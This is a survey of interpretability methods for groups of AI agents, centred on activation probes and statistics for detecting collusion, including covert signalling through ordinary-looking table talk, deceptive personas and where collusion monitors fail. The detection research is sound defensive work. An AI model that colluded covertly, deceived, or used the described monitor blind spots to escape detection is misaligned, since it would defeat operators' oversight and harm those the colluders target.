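# Multi-agent mechanistic interpretability: probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors for groups of interacting AI agents

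## What are the tools, and what changes when models interact?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by reading and changing its internal computations. Researchers developed its methods on single models, usually answering a single prompt. But language models increasingly run as agents, each with its own instructions, context and role. An agent can send messages or take actions, and may spend a whole run negotiating or voting with other agents. Multi-agent mechanistic interpretability applies the same methods to groups of interacting agents. Nearly all of its experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and most use small simulated groups of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect.

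### Reading and changing a single model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long vector of numbers for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers (Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, has 48), and each layer adds to it instead of overwriting it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, write the rule as

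h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is whatever that layer computes. The running total goes by the name of residual stream. Activations are the vectors a model computes internally while it reads and writes, and those in the residual stream are the ones that most studies of agents examine. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, lets the vector at the last token of a prompt carry traces of everything before it, so many experiments take their reading there.

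A linear probe is the cheapest instrument. The researcher collects activations from cases with known labels, say true and false statements, and fits a direction w and an offset b so that

score = h · w + b

comes out high for one label and low for the other. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds them up: for h = (2, −1, 0.5) and w = (1, 0, 2) it is 3. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the sum works the same way. The vector w is the probe direction.

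*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies a probe to a web agent. The agent, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received tasks on live websites and a list of the actions available on each page. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the model produced something that was not on the list, often a "Search" element that the page did not have. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted these errors before the model produced any output, with an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. This score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, a difference that van Duijn and colleagues call the causal gap.

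A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to list what is in an activation without labels. The difficulty they address is superposition: as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own nearly perpendicular direction, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. An SAE encodes the activation into a much longer vector c, keeps few of its entries above zero, and decodes it back:

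c = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec c + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖c‖₁, which penalises both a bad copy and the use of many features to make it. The activation on a French sentence about a broken promise might come out as 3.1 times a "promise" feature plus 1.7 times a "French text" feature plus a few small terms. People or models guess these names from the texts on which each feature is active. Aghzal and colleagues applied an SAE with 131,072 features to the web agent and found nothing they could interpret, since the features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated tokens. They suspect that an SAE trained on ordinary text lacks features for things that arise only when a model acts. That is plausible, but results from one SAE at one layer are weak evidence for it.

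Probes and SAEs only observe. A steering vector intervenes, by adding a chosen vector v to the activations while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the steering. If v points from rude replies towards polite ones, a positive α should make the model politer. Researchers often take v from a probe direction or from the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. In the web study, steering along a probe direction corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At the error rate in the data, that would mean about 277 repairs and 47 new mistakes per thousand actions. When the researchers changed the action list from JSON, a data format, to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and the vector lost much of its effect, even though the task was the same. The direction had evidently captured,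 in part, the prompt's format. This is a problem for groups, because agents with different roles routinely work from differently worded prompts.

Activation patching tests what a particular activation causes. The researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other:

effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

where P is the probability of the answer that belongs to the clean run. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The Eiffel Tower is in" and 0.1 after "The Colosseum is in". If one activation from the Eiffel Tower run lifts "Paris" to 0.7 in the Colosseum run, the effect is 0.75, and that activation carries most of what the model needs to know about the landmark.

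The method depends on two runs that differ in one controlled respect, and agents rarely produce such pairs. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create a failed run to compare with a successful one by deleting the chosen action from the web agent's list, but the model invented an action only 38% of the time, and the two runs diverged within a step. They also added noise to the list and then restored clean activations, which recovered up to 0.36 of the probability of "Search", compared with less than 0.02 for the task description. This showed that the list as a whole mattered, but they could not identify what about it mattered.

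### Two ways to score a detector

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a detector might give scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two episodes (complete runs of a group through a task) in which agents colluded, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two honest episodes. The colluding episode scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't depend on how rare positive cases are and doesn't require a threshold.

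Running a monitor requires a threshold. Recall at 1% false alarms is the share of real cases caught when the threshold is set so that one innocent case in a hundred raises an alarm. Even a monitor with high recall can create a lot of wasted checking. If ten episodes in 10,000 are collusive and recall is 80%, the monitor catches eight of them along with about a hundred innocent ones. When a detector moves to a new setting, its AUROC can also stay the same while its performance at the old threshold changes. For example, if every score rises by the same large amount, AUROC is unchanged but the old threshold flags nearly everything.

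### What interaction changes

Two agents that run the same weights would have the same activations if given the same context, so whatever distinguishes the buyer from the seller, or the liar from the agent it deceives, comes from their contexts. Because the agents share an activation space, a probe direction fitted on one can score the other without conversion. The scores may not remain accurate, as the change of list format showed, so their accuracy has to be tested.

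Agents built on different models don't share an activation space. The models may have different vector lengths and numbers of layers, and even when the sizes match, the same vector entry means different things in each model. One solution is to run both models on the same texts and learn a map from one model's activations to the other's. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports transferring both a hallucination probe and a steering intervention this way.

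A probe can lose accuracy when transferred between models even if the map between their activation spaces fits closely. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), the mapped vectors reached an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with their targets (1 means the same direction), but probes still lost accuracy on them, more so between model families than within one. Similarly, in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), flexible maps fitted the sample texts better than rigid rotations did but transferred probes worse.

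Having one model re-read what the others wrote takes less work than probing each model separately. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), researchers fed Qwen3-8B records of agents built on other models and applied a probe to Qwen's own activations. The probe detected exposure to instructions planted in the agents' material about as well as each model's own probe. But planted instructions appear in the text, whereas the second model would have nothing to read if an agent kept a plan out of its writing. A third approach, called a crosscoder in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), trains one dictionary of features for several models at once.

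Agents in a text-based system influence one another only through messages, meaning anything one agent produces that another later reads, including moves in a game. Agent A's activations affect A's words, which affect B's activations and then B's reply. If a researcher steers A and its words stay the same, the steering has no effect on B. If the words change, B's reply may change too, which changes A's next context, and the steered and unsteered conversations may soon have little in common. The effect on agents that the researcher did not steer is called spillover. This drift affects patching most. An experimenter can freeze the transcript and patch within a single turn, but the results then apply only to that turn.

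In studies of groups, a claim may concern a message, an agent, an episode or a population, meaning a larger set of agents or all groups of a kind. This is the claim's unit of analysis, and the evidence should consist of cases of that unit. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) makes claims at all four levels. Its agents all run Gemma 3 12B, each with a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona. Pairs of them play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player scores higher by betraying the other, but both score lower if they both betray than if they both cooperate. Each action has a one-in-ten chance of being reversed.

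They report that the deceptive persona's messages carry 0.02 bits of information about its next move, against roughly 0.5 bits for the other two personas. They also report that a probe separates a deceptive agent's planned betrayals from rounds in which it meant to cooperate but chance intervened, with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.65 for a classifier using the message text. The probe reads the token where the agent declares its move, so it may be detecting the choice itself rather than a standing intention to deceive. The sample is also small, because only 25 of the 1,261 rounds compared involve cooperative intent, and with fifteen games per pairing, all the rounds come from at most 45 games.

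In individual episodes, neutral and benevolent agents cooperated more when they could talk. To study populations, the researchers put average payoffs from the paired games into the replicator equation, ẋ_i = x_i[(Ax)_i − xᵀAx], under which a type spreads when it earns more than the average. With communication, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of 2,000 resampled payoff tables. The researchers calculated this result from two-player games and an assumption about how types spread, without running a population of agents.

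### Two meanings of "cross-agent probe"

The term "cross-agent probe" sometimes means a single probe applied to every member of a group. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a probe to look for collusion, in which some agents covertly cooperate towards an outcome that harms others or that the operator did not approve. The probe scores each agent from that agent's own activations, and a separate rule turns the scores into a verdict on the group.

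In the other usage, a probe trained on one agent's activations predicts something about another agent. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B to recover facts that the player could not see: an opponent's strategy in a repeated game, an opponent's card in a form of poker, and the identity of the odd one out in a word game. In four of five comparisons, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answer when asked directly. The exception was a secret word, for which the researchers could not use an ordinary linear probe and instead used a cruder comparison with word embeddings.

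A probe might succeed by doing the inference itself, from data the model merely holds. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw facts in the prompt. It performed nearly as well as the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. For harder targets, such as the opponent's type, it stayed near chance, so the model seems to have done some of the inference for those targets itself.

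Such a probe recovers one agent's estimate of another. That estimate can be wrong, so reading A's beliefs about B cannot replace probing B directly, even when both run the same weights. The agent may also fail to use its estimate. Playing optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games, which is another example of the causal gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses.

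### Position papers and early experiments

The first experiments were limited. A 2025 hackathon project, later written up on an online forum, logged SAE features while two agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma. Features with labels about deception were active under almost every strategy. The prompt described the players as arrested suspects under pressure from a prosecutor, so its wording alone might explain this result.

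In December 2025, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht set out a research agenda in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*. They argue that good behaviour in isolated models need not carry over to groups, and that earlier studies of groups recorded failures without explaining them. They single out toxic agreement, where agents echo and amplify one another's harmful content, and groupthink, where pressure to conform suppresses a better answer. They want researchers to measure individual agents, their interactions and the whole system, and to write up each failure as a "mechanism card". The card would list the components responsible, with causal evidence, as well as how information passes between agents, testable predictions, places to intervene and validation results. To repair a failure, researchers would identify the smallest component that explains it, test a change by steering,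 make the change permanent by retraining a few parameters, and then stress-test the result.

All of these claims rest on argument alone. The paper's one worked case is an invented scenario in which two agents discuss whether to exclude "Group X" from a forum. An attention head in one agent copies the other's last harmful token, and a steering vector reduces the copying. Lee and colleagues ran no experiment to find such a head.

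The scenario also assumes that a failure can be traced to a part small enough to adjust. A second position paper, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to doubt this. It presents an earlier version of the web-agent study, with data from one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of failure. After an extensive search over combinations of components, the best adjustment repaired 8.9% of the invented actions and damaged 2.4% of the valid ones. Copying a token from a peer is simpler than choosing a strategy for a website and may well be easier to trace to a small part of a model, but nobody had shown this for a group of agents when either paper appeared.

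In the second paper, Aghzal and colleagues distinguish surface-level failures, such as a malformed command, from trajectory-level failures, in which each step looks sensible but the plan is wrong. They argue that existing tools suit surface-level failures because using them assumes that a few components are responsible, that comparable runs exist, and that everything relevant happens inside the model. They call for benchmarks with known causes of failure, methods for finding causes spread over many components and steps, better ways to build matched runs, SAEs trained on records of agents acting, and ways to follow a plan as it forms. They also argue that behavioural testing is not enough, because it shows when agents fail but not why.

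They cover only a single agent acting over time. The assumption that everything relevant happens inside the model looks weakest in a group, where each agent's environment includes other models whose replies depend on that agent's latest output.

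## How can readings from single agents be combined into a verdict on a group?

A probe gives one number for each agent. An operator worried about collusion needs a verdict on the whole episode, and usually doesn't know how many agents might be involved or which ones. Rose and colleagues treat this as combining noisy sensors, with one probe per agent. They test their framework, HELIOS, on a benchmark they built, NARCBench. The method requires access to the activations of all the agents, so it suits companies that run their own models or open-weight ones.

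### From activations to one score per agent

The training data come from NARCBench's main tier, which has 50 scenarios in 17 domains, including medical ethics, auditing and food safety. Four agents form a committee that chooses between two options, one fair and the other the colluders' target. In a collusion episode, two agents receive a brief and agree on their approach in a private channel. All four then discuss the case in public for three rounds and submit recommendations. Each scenario also has a control episode with four honest agents, which makes 100 episodes. The researchers kept only the collusion episodes in which both colluders voted for the target and showed some sign of coordinating, which left 36 of the 50.

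A probe could do well on such data by detecting incidental differences in wording. To make that harder, Rose and colleagues varied the agents' names, the option labels and the phrasing of the briefs. They also made some honest agents aggressive, so that forceful language would not distinguish colluders.

They read activations at the last token of each agent's public message, in layers 26 to 30 of the 64 in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and average them over the three public rounds. They rescale each entry to zero mean and unit variance, then fit a logistic regression (a linear classifier) to separate colluders from the honest agents in the same episodes. The probe direction d is the classifier's weight vector scaled to length one, and agent j, with rescaled activations z_j, gets the score s_j = z_j · d.

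The 36 episodes contain only 144 agents, half of them colluders, while each activation in Qwen3-32B has 5,120 entries. Having so few examples may be why more flexible probes did worse. On tasks unlike the training data, a small neural network averaged an AUROC of 0.56 with Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.81 for logistic regression.

### Testing for an unknown subgroup

A subgroup of two or more agents colludes if its members have communicated, directly or through others, and all take a harmful action. The null hypothesis is that no subgroup colludes, and the alternative is that at least one does. Rose and colleagues would prefer to also require that the communication caused the action, but checking this would mean re-running episodes with messages removed. A group of n agents has 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible subgroups of two or more, which is 11 for four agents and 247 for eight.

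If only one subgroup could collude, and the operator knew how collusion would change its scores, the best test would be a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed scores if that subgroup colludes divided by their probability if nobody does. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false alarm rate detects more real cases.

When the operator doesn't know which subgroup might be colluding, no single test is best for every possibility. Suppose that scores are independent and normally distributed, and that collusion raises a colluder's average score. The best test for collusion between agents 1 and 2 adds up their scores and ignores everyone else's, so it can't detect collusion between agents 3 and 4. The operator has to compromise, either by taking the likelihood ratio for whichever subgroup fits the scores best (the generalised likelihood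 ratio) or by averaging the ratio over all subgroups.

Even among rules that treat all agents alike, the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how much collusion shifts their scores. For example, suppose 100 agents have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when honest, and two tests, one using the highest score and the other the average, each give false alarms in 1% of honest groups. If collusion raises a single agent's mean score to 5, the highest-score test detects it about 90% of the time and the average-score test about 3%. If collusion raises the mean scores of 50 agents by 0.8 each, the highest-score test detects it about 9% of the time and the average-score test about 95%. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every subgroup size and signal strength, and think one is unlikely to exist.

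### Five statistics and a scan

They therefore compare five statistics. Write s₁ for the highest score in the group, s₂ for the next highest, and so on. Peak Suspicion is simply

S_peak = s₁

If honest scores are normal with a known mean and spread, this is equivalent to the generalised likelihood ratio for the case in which one colluder's score rises. Deception Split assumes two colluders among four agents:

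S_split = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − (s₃ + s₄)/2

Deception Split follows from the same theory when both colluders' scores rise by the same unknown amount. Because it is a difference, it does not change if a new prompt format raises all four scores equally, whereas Peak Suspicion would rise and might cross its threshold. For the same reason, Deception Split cannot detect collusion that raises everyone's score.

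The other three statistics are heuristics. The Asymmetry Probe feeds the variance, range, mean and Deception Split of the scores into a second logistic regression, trained on collusion and control episodes. Sorted Concatenation sorts the agents by score and joins their full activation vectors end to end, which gives 20,480 numbers for four agents running Qwen3-32B. It compresses these to 50 numbers and trains a classifier on them. Sorting keeps the most suspicious agent in the same position in the classifier's input, whatever its role or name.

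Activation Alignment doesn't use the probe at all. It is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of agents, six pairs in a group of four:

S_align = average of cos(z_i, z_j) over pairs i < j

The idea is that sending and reading covert signals changes how agents process the same text, so the similarities may shift even when no agent has a high score.

Deception Split depends on knowing that there are two colluders. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, avoid this assumption with a scan statistic, a method that statisticians first developed for finding clusters on maps. For each candidate subgroup C, they compute

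S(C) = (mean inside C − mean outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|)

where |C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents inside and outside C. The denominator allows for the extra noise in averages over few agents. The largest S(C) is the group's risk score, and the subgroup that produces it is the list of suspects.

If four agents score 3.1, 2.7, 0.2 and −0.4, Peak Suspicion is 3.1 and Deception Split is 2.9 − (−0.1) = 3.0. The scan gives 1.96 for the top agent alone, 3.0 for the top two and 2.08 for the top three, so it picks the top two. If the third agent colludes as well and the scores are 3.1, 2.9, 2.7 and −0.4, Deception Split drops to 1.85 because it counts one colluder on the honest side. The scan picks the top three, for which it gives 2.86.

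The search takes little compute because the best subgroup of each size consists of the top scorers. With eight agents, the scan sorts the scores and checks seven subgroups instead of 254. Rose and colleagues derived essentially the same rule as a version of Deception Split for cases where the subgroup's size is unknown, but did not test it.

Mohsin and Rahman also try a likelihood-ratio scan. For each agent, it calculates how many times more probable the agent's score would be for a colluder than for an honest agent, and takes the logarithm. It then adds up the positive values. If scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and with mean 0 for honest agents and 3 for colluders, the logarithm for an agent with score s would be 3s − 4.5. The first set of scores above would give 4.8, 3.6, −3.9 and −5.7, for a group risk of 8.4 with the top two agents as suspects. Unlike S(C),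 this scan requires a model of how colluders score.

The comparison covered 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 episodes without collusion, in groups of three to eight agents running Qwen3-14B. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Peak Suspicion caught 86% of attempts, the likelihood-ratio scan 85% and S(C) 76%. All three had an AUROC of 0.99. S(C) was the best at identifying the colluders, and matched the true coalition exactly. Deception Split worked best with two colluders and did far worse with larger coalitions. In this test, S(C) was therefore useful for identifying colluders rather than for detecting that collusion had occurred. Identifying them was easier because the scores mostly reflected which agents held the brief.

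### Results on NARCBench

NARCBench has two further tiers that Rose and colleagues kept out of training. The transfer tier changes the structure of the task. It covers code review, stock recommendations, a software release pipeline, a shared knowledge base, a research report and a news story, with six scenarios of each and 72 episodes in all. The agents have different roles and often work in sequence. The covert-signalling tier has 20 games of blackjack, each played with and without collusion. With collusion, one agent tracks the cards and passes information to a partner through ordinary-looking table talk.

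The researchers tested four open models: Qwen3-32B, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In the main tier, they tested each domain with a probe trained on the other 16. Four of the five statistics gave an AUROC of 1.00 on every model, and the fifth, Activation Alignment, gave 0.91 to 1.00. They then applied probes trained on the main tier to the other two tiers without retraining. Each cell below gives AUROC on the transfer tier, then on the covert-signalling tier.

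| Model | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split | Sorted Concatenation | Activation Alignment | Asymmetry Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |

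The best statistic for each model reaches 0.99 to 1.00 on covert signalling, but which statistic is best varies by model, and an operator would have to choose one before seeing the results. Activation Alignment works almost perfectly for GPT-OSS-20B but is the worst choice for the DeepSeek model. Its direction is also unreliable on the transfer tier. With Qwen3-32B, its AUROC is 0.28 for the software pipeline and 0.71 for news stories, so collusion tended to move the similarities in opposite directions in the two tasks. The GPT-OSS-20B transfer figures cover only three kinds of task, because in the other three the agents refused to collude or the attempts failed the researchers' checks.

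How much activations add to reading the text depends on what information the model reading it has. When prompted to watch the table talk for anything suspicious, Qwen3-32B flagged one of the 20 collusive games. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, flagged 11 when given examples from the committee scenarios, the only data the probes had. It flagged all 20 when given examples of similar covert signalling, and it raised no false alarms in either case.

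A high AUROC can also accompany low recall when few false alarms are allowed. On the transfer tier with Llama-3.1-70B, Deception Split has an AUROC of 0.92, but its recall at 1% false alarms is only 0.38. That recall figure is uncertain because the tier has only 36 control episodes. A 1% limit therefore allows no false alarms among them, and seeing none would be compatible with a true rate as high as 8%. When Mohsin and Rahman ran the published code and pooled the task types, the best statistic for each released model reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85, with recall of 17% to 23%. On covert signalling, by contrast, Rose and colleagues report perfect recall at the same false-alarm rate for Activation Alignment with Llama.

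### How false alarms grow with the group

A threshold that rarely flags a single honest agent may often flag at least one agent in an honest group. If each honest agent has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, and the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of n agents crosses it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table shows this chance, the per-agent rate that would keep the group's rate at 1%, and the threshold that per-agent rate implies if scores are normally distributed, in standard deviations above the honest mean.

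| Agents | False alarms at 1% per agent | Rate per agent for 1% overall | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2.33 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.25% | 2.81 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.063% | 3.23 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.016% | 3.60 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.0039% | 3.95 |

The threshold rises slowly as the group grows, so a strong signal in one agent can still stand out among hundreds. The threshold is hard to check, because a rate of 0.0039% is about one agent in 25,000, and an operator would need scores from far more than 25,000 honest agents to estimate it directly.

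Agents' scores are unlikely to be independent. Agents in a discussion read the same transcript, often with the same weights, and a conversation about fraud may raise all their scores together. Suppose half the variation in scores is common to everyone in an episode. With 256 agents and the 1% threshold, about a third of honest groups would then trigger an alarm, compared with 92% if scores were independent. The average number of agents over the threshold is 2.56 per group in both cases, so the high scores are concentrated in fewer episodes. An honest group that triggers an alarm would have about eight agents over the threshold instead of about three, which can look a lot like a coalition.

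Rose and colleagues assume that agents' scores are independent when they derive Peak Suspicion and Deception Split, but they acknowledge that this will not generally hold. Correcting for dependence would require an estimate of how the scores vary together. Shared variation also makes links between agents hard to interpret. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) look for coalitions by measuring how much one agent's activations reveal about another's, then dividing the group where these links are weakest. They warn that a strong link may come from a shared prompt or common input rather than any interaction.

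Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, compare agents in pairs and try to subtract what the whole group has in common. They express each activation as a weighted list of words the model is disposed to say. For each word, they calculate how strongly two agents share it, then subtract the average for pairs of one of these agents and an outsider. They average the positive differences over words, layers and turns to score the pair, and give the group the score of its highest-scoring pair. The method needs no labelled examples of collusion. Averaged over four models, its AUROC was 0.921 on NARCBench's main tier and 0.991 on covert signalling, compared with 0.993 and 0.999 for the trained probes.

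The subtraction method had an AUROC of 0.519 on the transfer tier, close to guessing, while the trained probes reached 0.729. The method works if honest agents are interchangeable, but in a code review, two honest reviewers have more in common with each other than with the developer, so they can look like a colluding pair. The tier also supplied only one observation per agent, and the method improves with more turns. Scoring pairs also scales poorly, because four agents form six pairs but 256 form 32,640.

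Results were mixed when Rose and colleagues repeated their experiment with a larger group of eight agents running Qwen3-32B. Covert signalling remained easy to detect, but on the transfer tier with two colluders, Peak Suspicion fell from 0.84 with four agents to 0.51 with eight, and Deception Split fell from 0.88 to 0.58. The extra chances for a false alarm in a larger group can't explain the whole drop. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, doubling the group would lower Peak Suspicion only to about 0.8, so the scores themselves probably separated colluders from honest agents less well in these longer, busier conversations. Sorted Concatenation did best, at 0.64 with two colluders and 0.74 with four.

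*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.917 in simulated auctions with up to 100 bidders, all running the same model. Its monitor combines unusual activations with estimates of how one agent's internal state affects another's actions. With 100 bidders, the monitor had to watch only about 20 of the 9,900 possible sender–receiver pairs to cover every scheduled exchange within the cartel. An operator can keep the number of comparisons this small only by knowing which pairs to watch.

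An operator can avoid assuming that agents are independent by setting the threshold on complete honest episodes instead of single agents, because these episodes already include any dependence among the agents. Mohsin and Rahman compute the group statistic for m honest episodes and sort the values from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the value in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up. A 1% rate requires at least 99 honest episodes, because with fewer the position is past the end of the list. The method still assumes that future honest episodes resemble the ones used for calibration. When the researchers moved a monitor between committee votes and code review, AUROC stayed above 0.96, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other.

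### Adding up evidence over rounds

Evidence that is too weak in one round may be convincing after several. The operator again has to choose between the highest score and the sum, this time across rounds. Rose and colleagues show that the highest score works best when collusion is rare but produces strong signals, and the sum works best when collusion is constant but its signals are faint.

Checking after every round creates more chances for a false alarm, just as adding agents does. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports false-alarm rates for systems that use a language model to grade outputs. A standard test, repeated at each new observation without correction, raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A method designed for repeated checking raised them in 3%.

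A monitor can test for collusion as if it were making a fair bet against the hypothesis that nobody colludes. It starts with one unit of money and multiplies its total each round by a factor whose expected value is at most 1 if nobody colludes. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of the total ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. A monitor that raises the alarm when the total reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however often it checks.

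The likelihood ratio is one suitable factor. If an honest agent's scores have mean 0, a colluder's have mean 1, and both have standard deviation 1, a score s multiplies the total by exp(s − 0.5). Scores of 1.5, 0.8, 2.1, 1.2 and 1.6 bring the total to 2.7, 3.7, 18, 37 and 110, which triggers the alarm in the fifth round. None of these scores would have exceeded the single-round threshold of 2.33.

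Rose and colleagues propose a recipe for statistics without a known likelihood. The monitor first needs a p-value for each round, the probability that an honest group would produce a statistic at least as high. It converts the p-value p into a factor

F(p) = (1 − p + p log p) / (p (log p)²)

and multiplies the factors together. A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 4.5, 0.05 gives 1.8 and 0.5 gives 0.64. Three rounds at 0.01 take the total to only 88, so even that much evidence would not trigger an alarm by the end of a three-round NARCBench discussion. Eight rounds at 0.05 would just reach 100.

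They have not yet tested this recipe. It may be difficult to apply to conversations, because each factor must be fair given everything that happened in earlier rounds. An honest agent with an unusual role may score high every time it speaks, and multiplying its factors would count the same peculiarity repeatedly. Estimating the threshold from data also weakens the guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind for single-agent runs. Its calibrated threshold makes the alarm more sensitive, but the false-alarm limit holds only with high probability over the choice of calibration data.

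A simpler option for discussions of fixed length is to set the threshold for the whole discussion. Mohsin and Rahman chose one that only 1% of honest episodes would cross at any point in four rounds, which accounts for the repeated checks. They considered using each agent's latest score, its average so far, or CUSUM, a running total used in engineering to detect changes in a process. Using the highest latest score among the agents, their live alarm caught 93% of collusion attempts and gave false alarms in 0.8% of episodes without collusion. It usually went off in the round in which the brief arrived, before any evidence could accumulate over rounds.

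## What does a probe for collusion detect?

The live alarm that Mohsin and Rahman tested usually went off in the round when the colluders received their brief. They had barely acted on the instruction to collude by then, so the probe may have been responding to the instruction itself. NARCBench can't rule this out, because all its colluders had a brief and followed it, and none of its honest agents had one. A probe that detected only the brief would score as well as one that detected a decision to collude.

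Deception probes for single models already have this difficulty. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common way to train them. Researchers give a model the same factual statement as its response, once after an honest system prompt and once after a dishonest one, and train a classifier to predict which prompt the model had. The label records which instruction the model received, regardless of whether it would have followed it.

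Rose and colleagues tried to keep their probe from classifying prompts. They put the secret brief only in the colluders' system prompts and gave all four agents an identical user prompt in the final round. But the identical prompt does not hide the brief, because attention carries information from the system prompt to later tokens. They also trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents. It failed, as it should, but neither half had a brief, so this doesn't show whether the main probe detects briefs. They also cite transfer between tasks as reassurance, but the colluders in the transfer tier have secret instructions too. Episodes in which agents received a brief and ignored it could have shown whether the probe detects collusion or the brief, but the researchers had dropped them from the training data.

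### Adding agents who refuse

Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark that includes decliners, agents that receive the brief and refuse it. In it, groups of three to eight agents running Qwen3-14B discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and a target. In most types of episode, some agents receive a private instruction in one of the first three rounds.

| Type of episode | What the selected agents receive | Episodes | All of them vote for the target |
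|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | The brief and a private channel | 1,000 | 41% |
| Decliners | The same, plus a note that they have decided not to take part | 300 | 4% |
| Honest coordination | An instruction with an honest motive and a private channel | 600 | 2% |
| Open preference | A preference for the target, which they may disclose | 150 | 1% |
| Cost pressure | Nothing private; the chair publicly favours the target | 150 | – |
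| Lone deceivers | The brief, with an instruction to act alone | 300 | 43% |
| Control | Nothing | 700 | – |
| Free choice | The brief, with a note that taking part is up to them | 900 | – |
| Honest free choice | The honest instruction, with the same freedom | 200 | – |

The paper reports 2,500 committee episodes, which is the sum of the first six rows; all nine rows add up to 4,300. In another 1,476 episodes, the same types of agent sit on a board that decides whether to merge a flawed code change. Each instruction has five wordings, and the researchers always tested a probe on scenarios and wordings that were not in its training data.

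An earlier version of the benchmark lacked most of the look-alikes, and a probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on it. The probe scored failed attempts as high as successful ones and flagged every "colluder" that had no partner. This suggested that the probe was using a shortcut, so the researchers added the harder cases to remove it.

They state the underlying problem as a rule about contrasts, or comparisons between two groups of agents. An AUROC is evidence about one variable only if the groups differ in that variable and nothing else, apart from what the agents write as a result. Suppose a probe gives a score of 3 to any agent with a brief and 0 to any agent without one. Its AUROC is 1.00 for colluders against honest agents, who have no brief, but 0.50 for colluders against decliners, who have one and also score 3.

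| Contrast | What a high AUROC could reflect |
|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents (the published recipe) | The instruction, the goal or the decision |
| Colluders and decliners, with their full context | The note about declining, the goal or the decision |
| Colluders and decliners, without the brief and private messages | Only what the agents wrote |
| Agents with the same collusion brief who did or did not act on it | The decision |
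| Free choosers who joined or refused | The decision |
| Agents with a collusive goal in their weights and agents without one | The goal, the decision or some other trace of the training text |
| Any episodes scored after the vote | The outcome |

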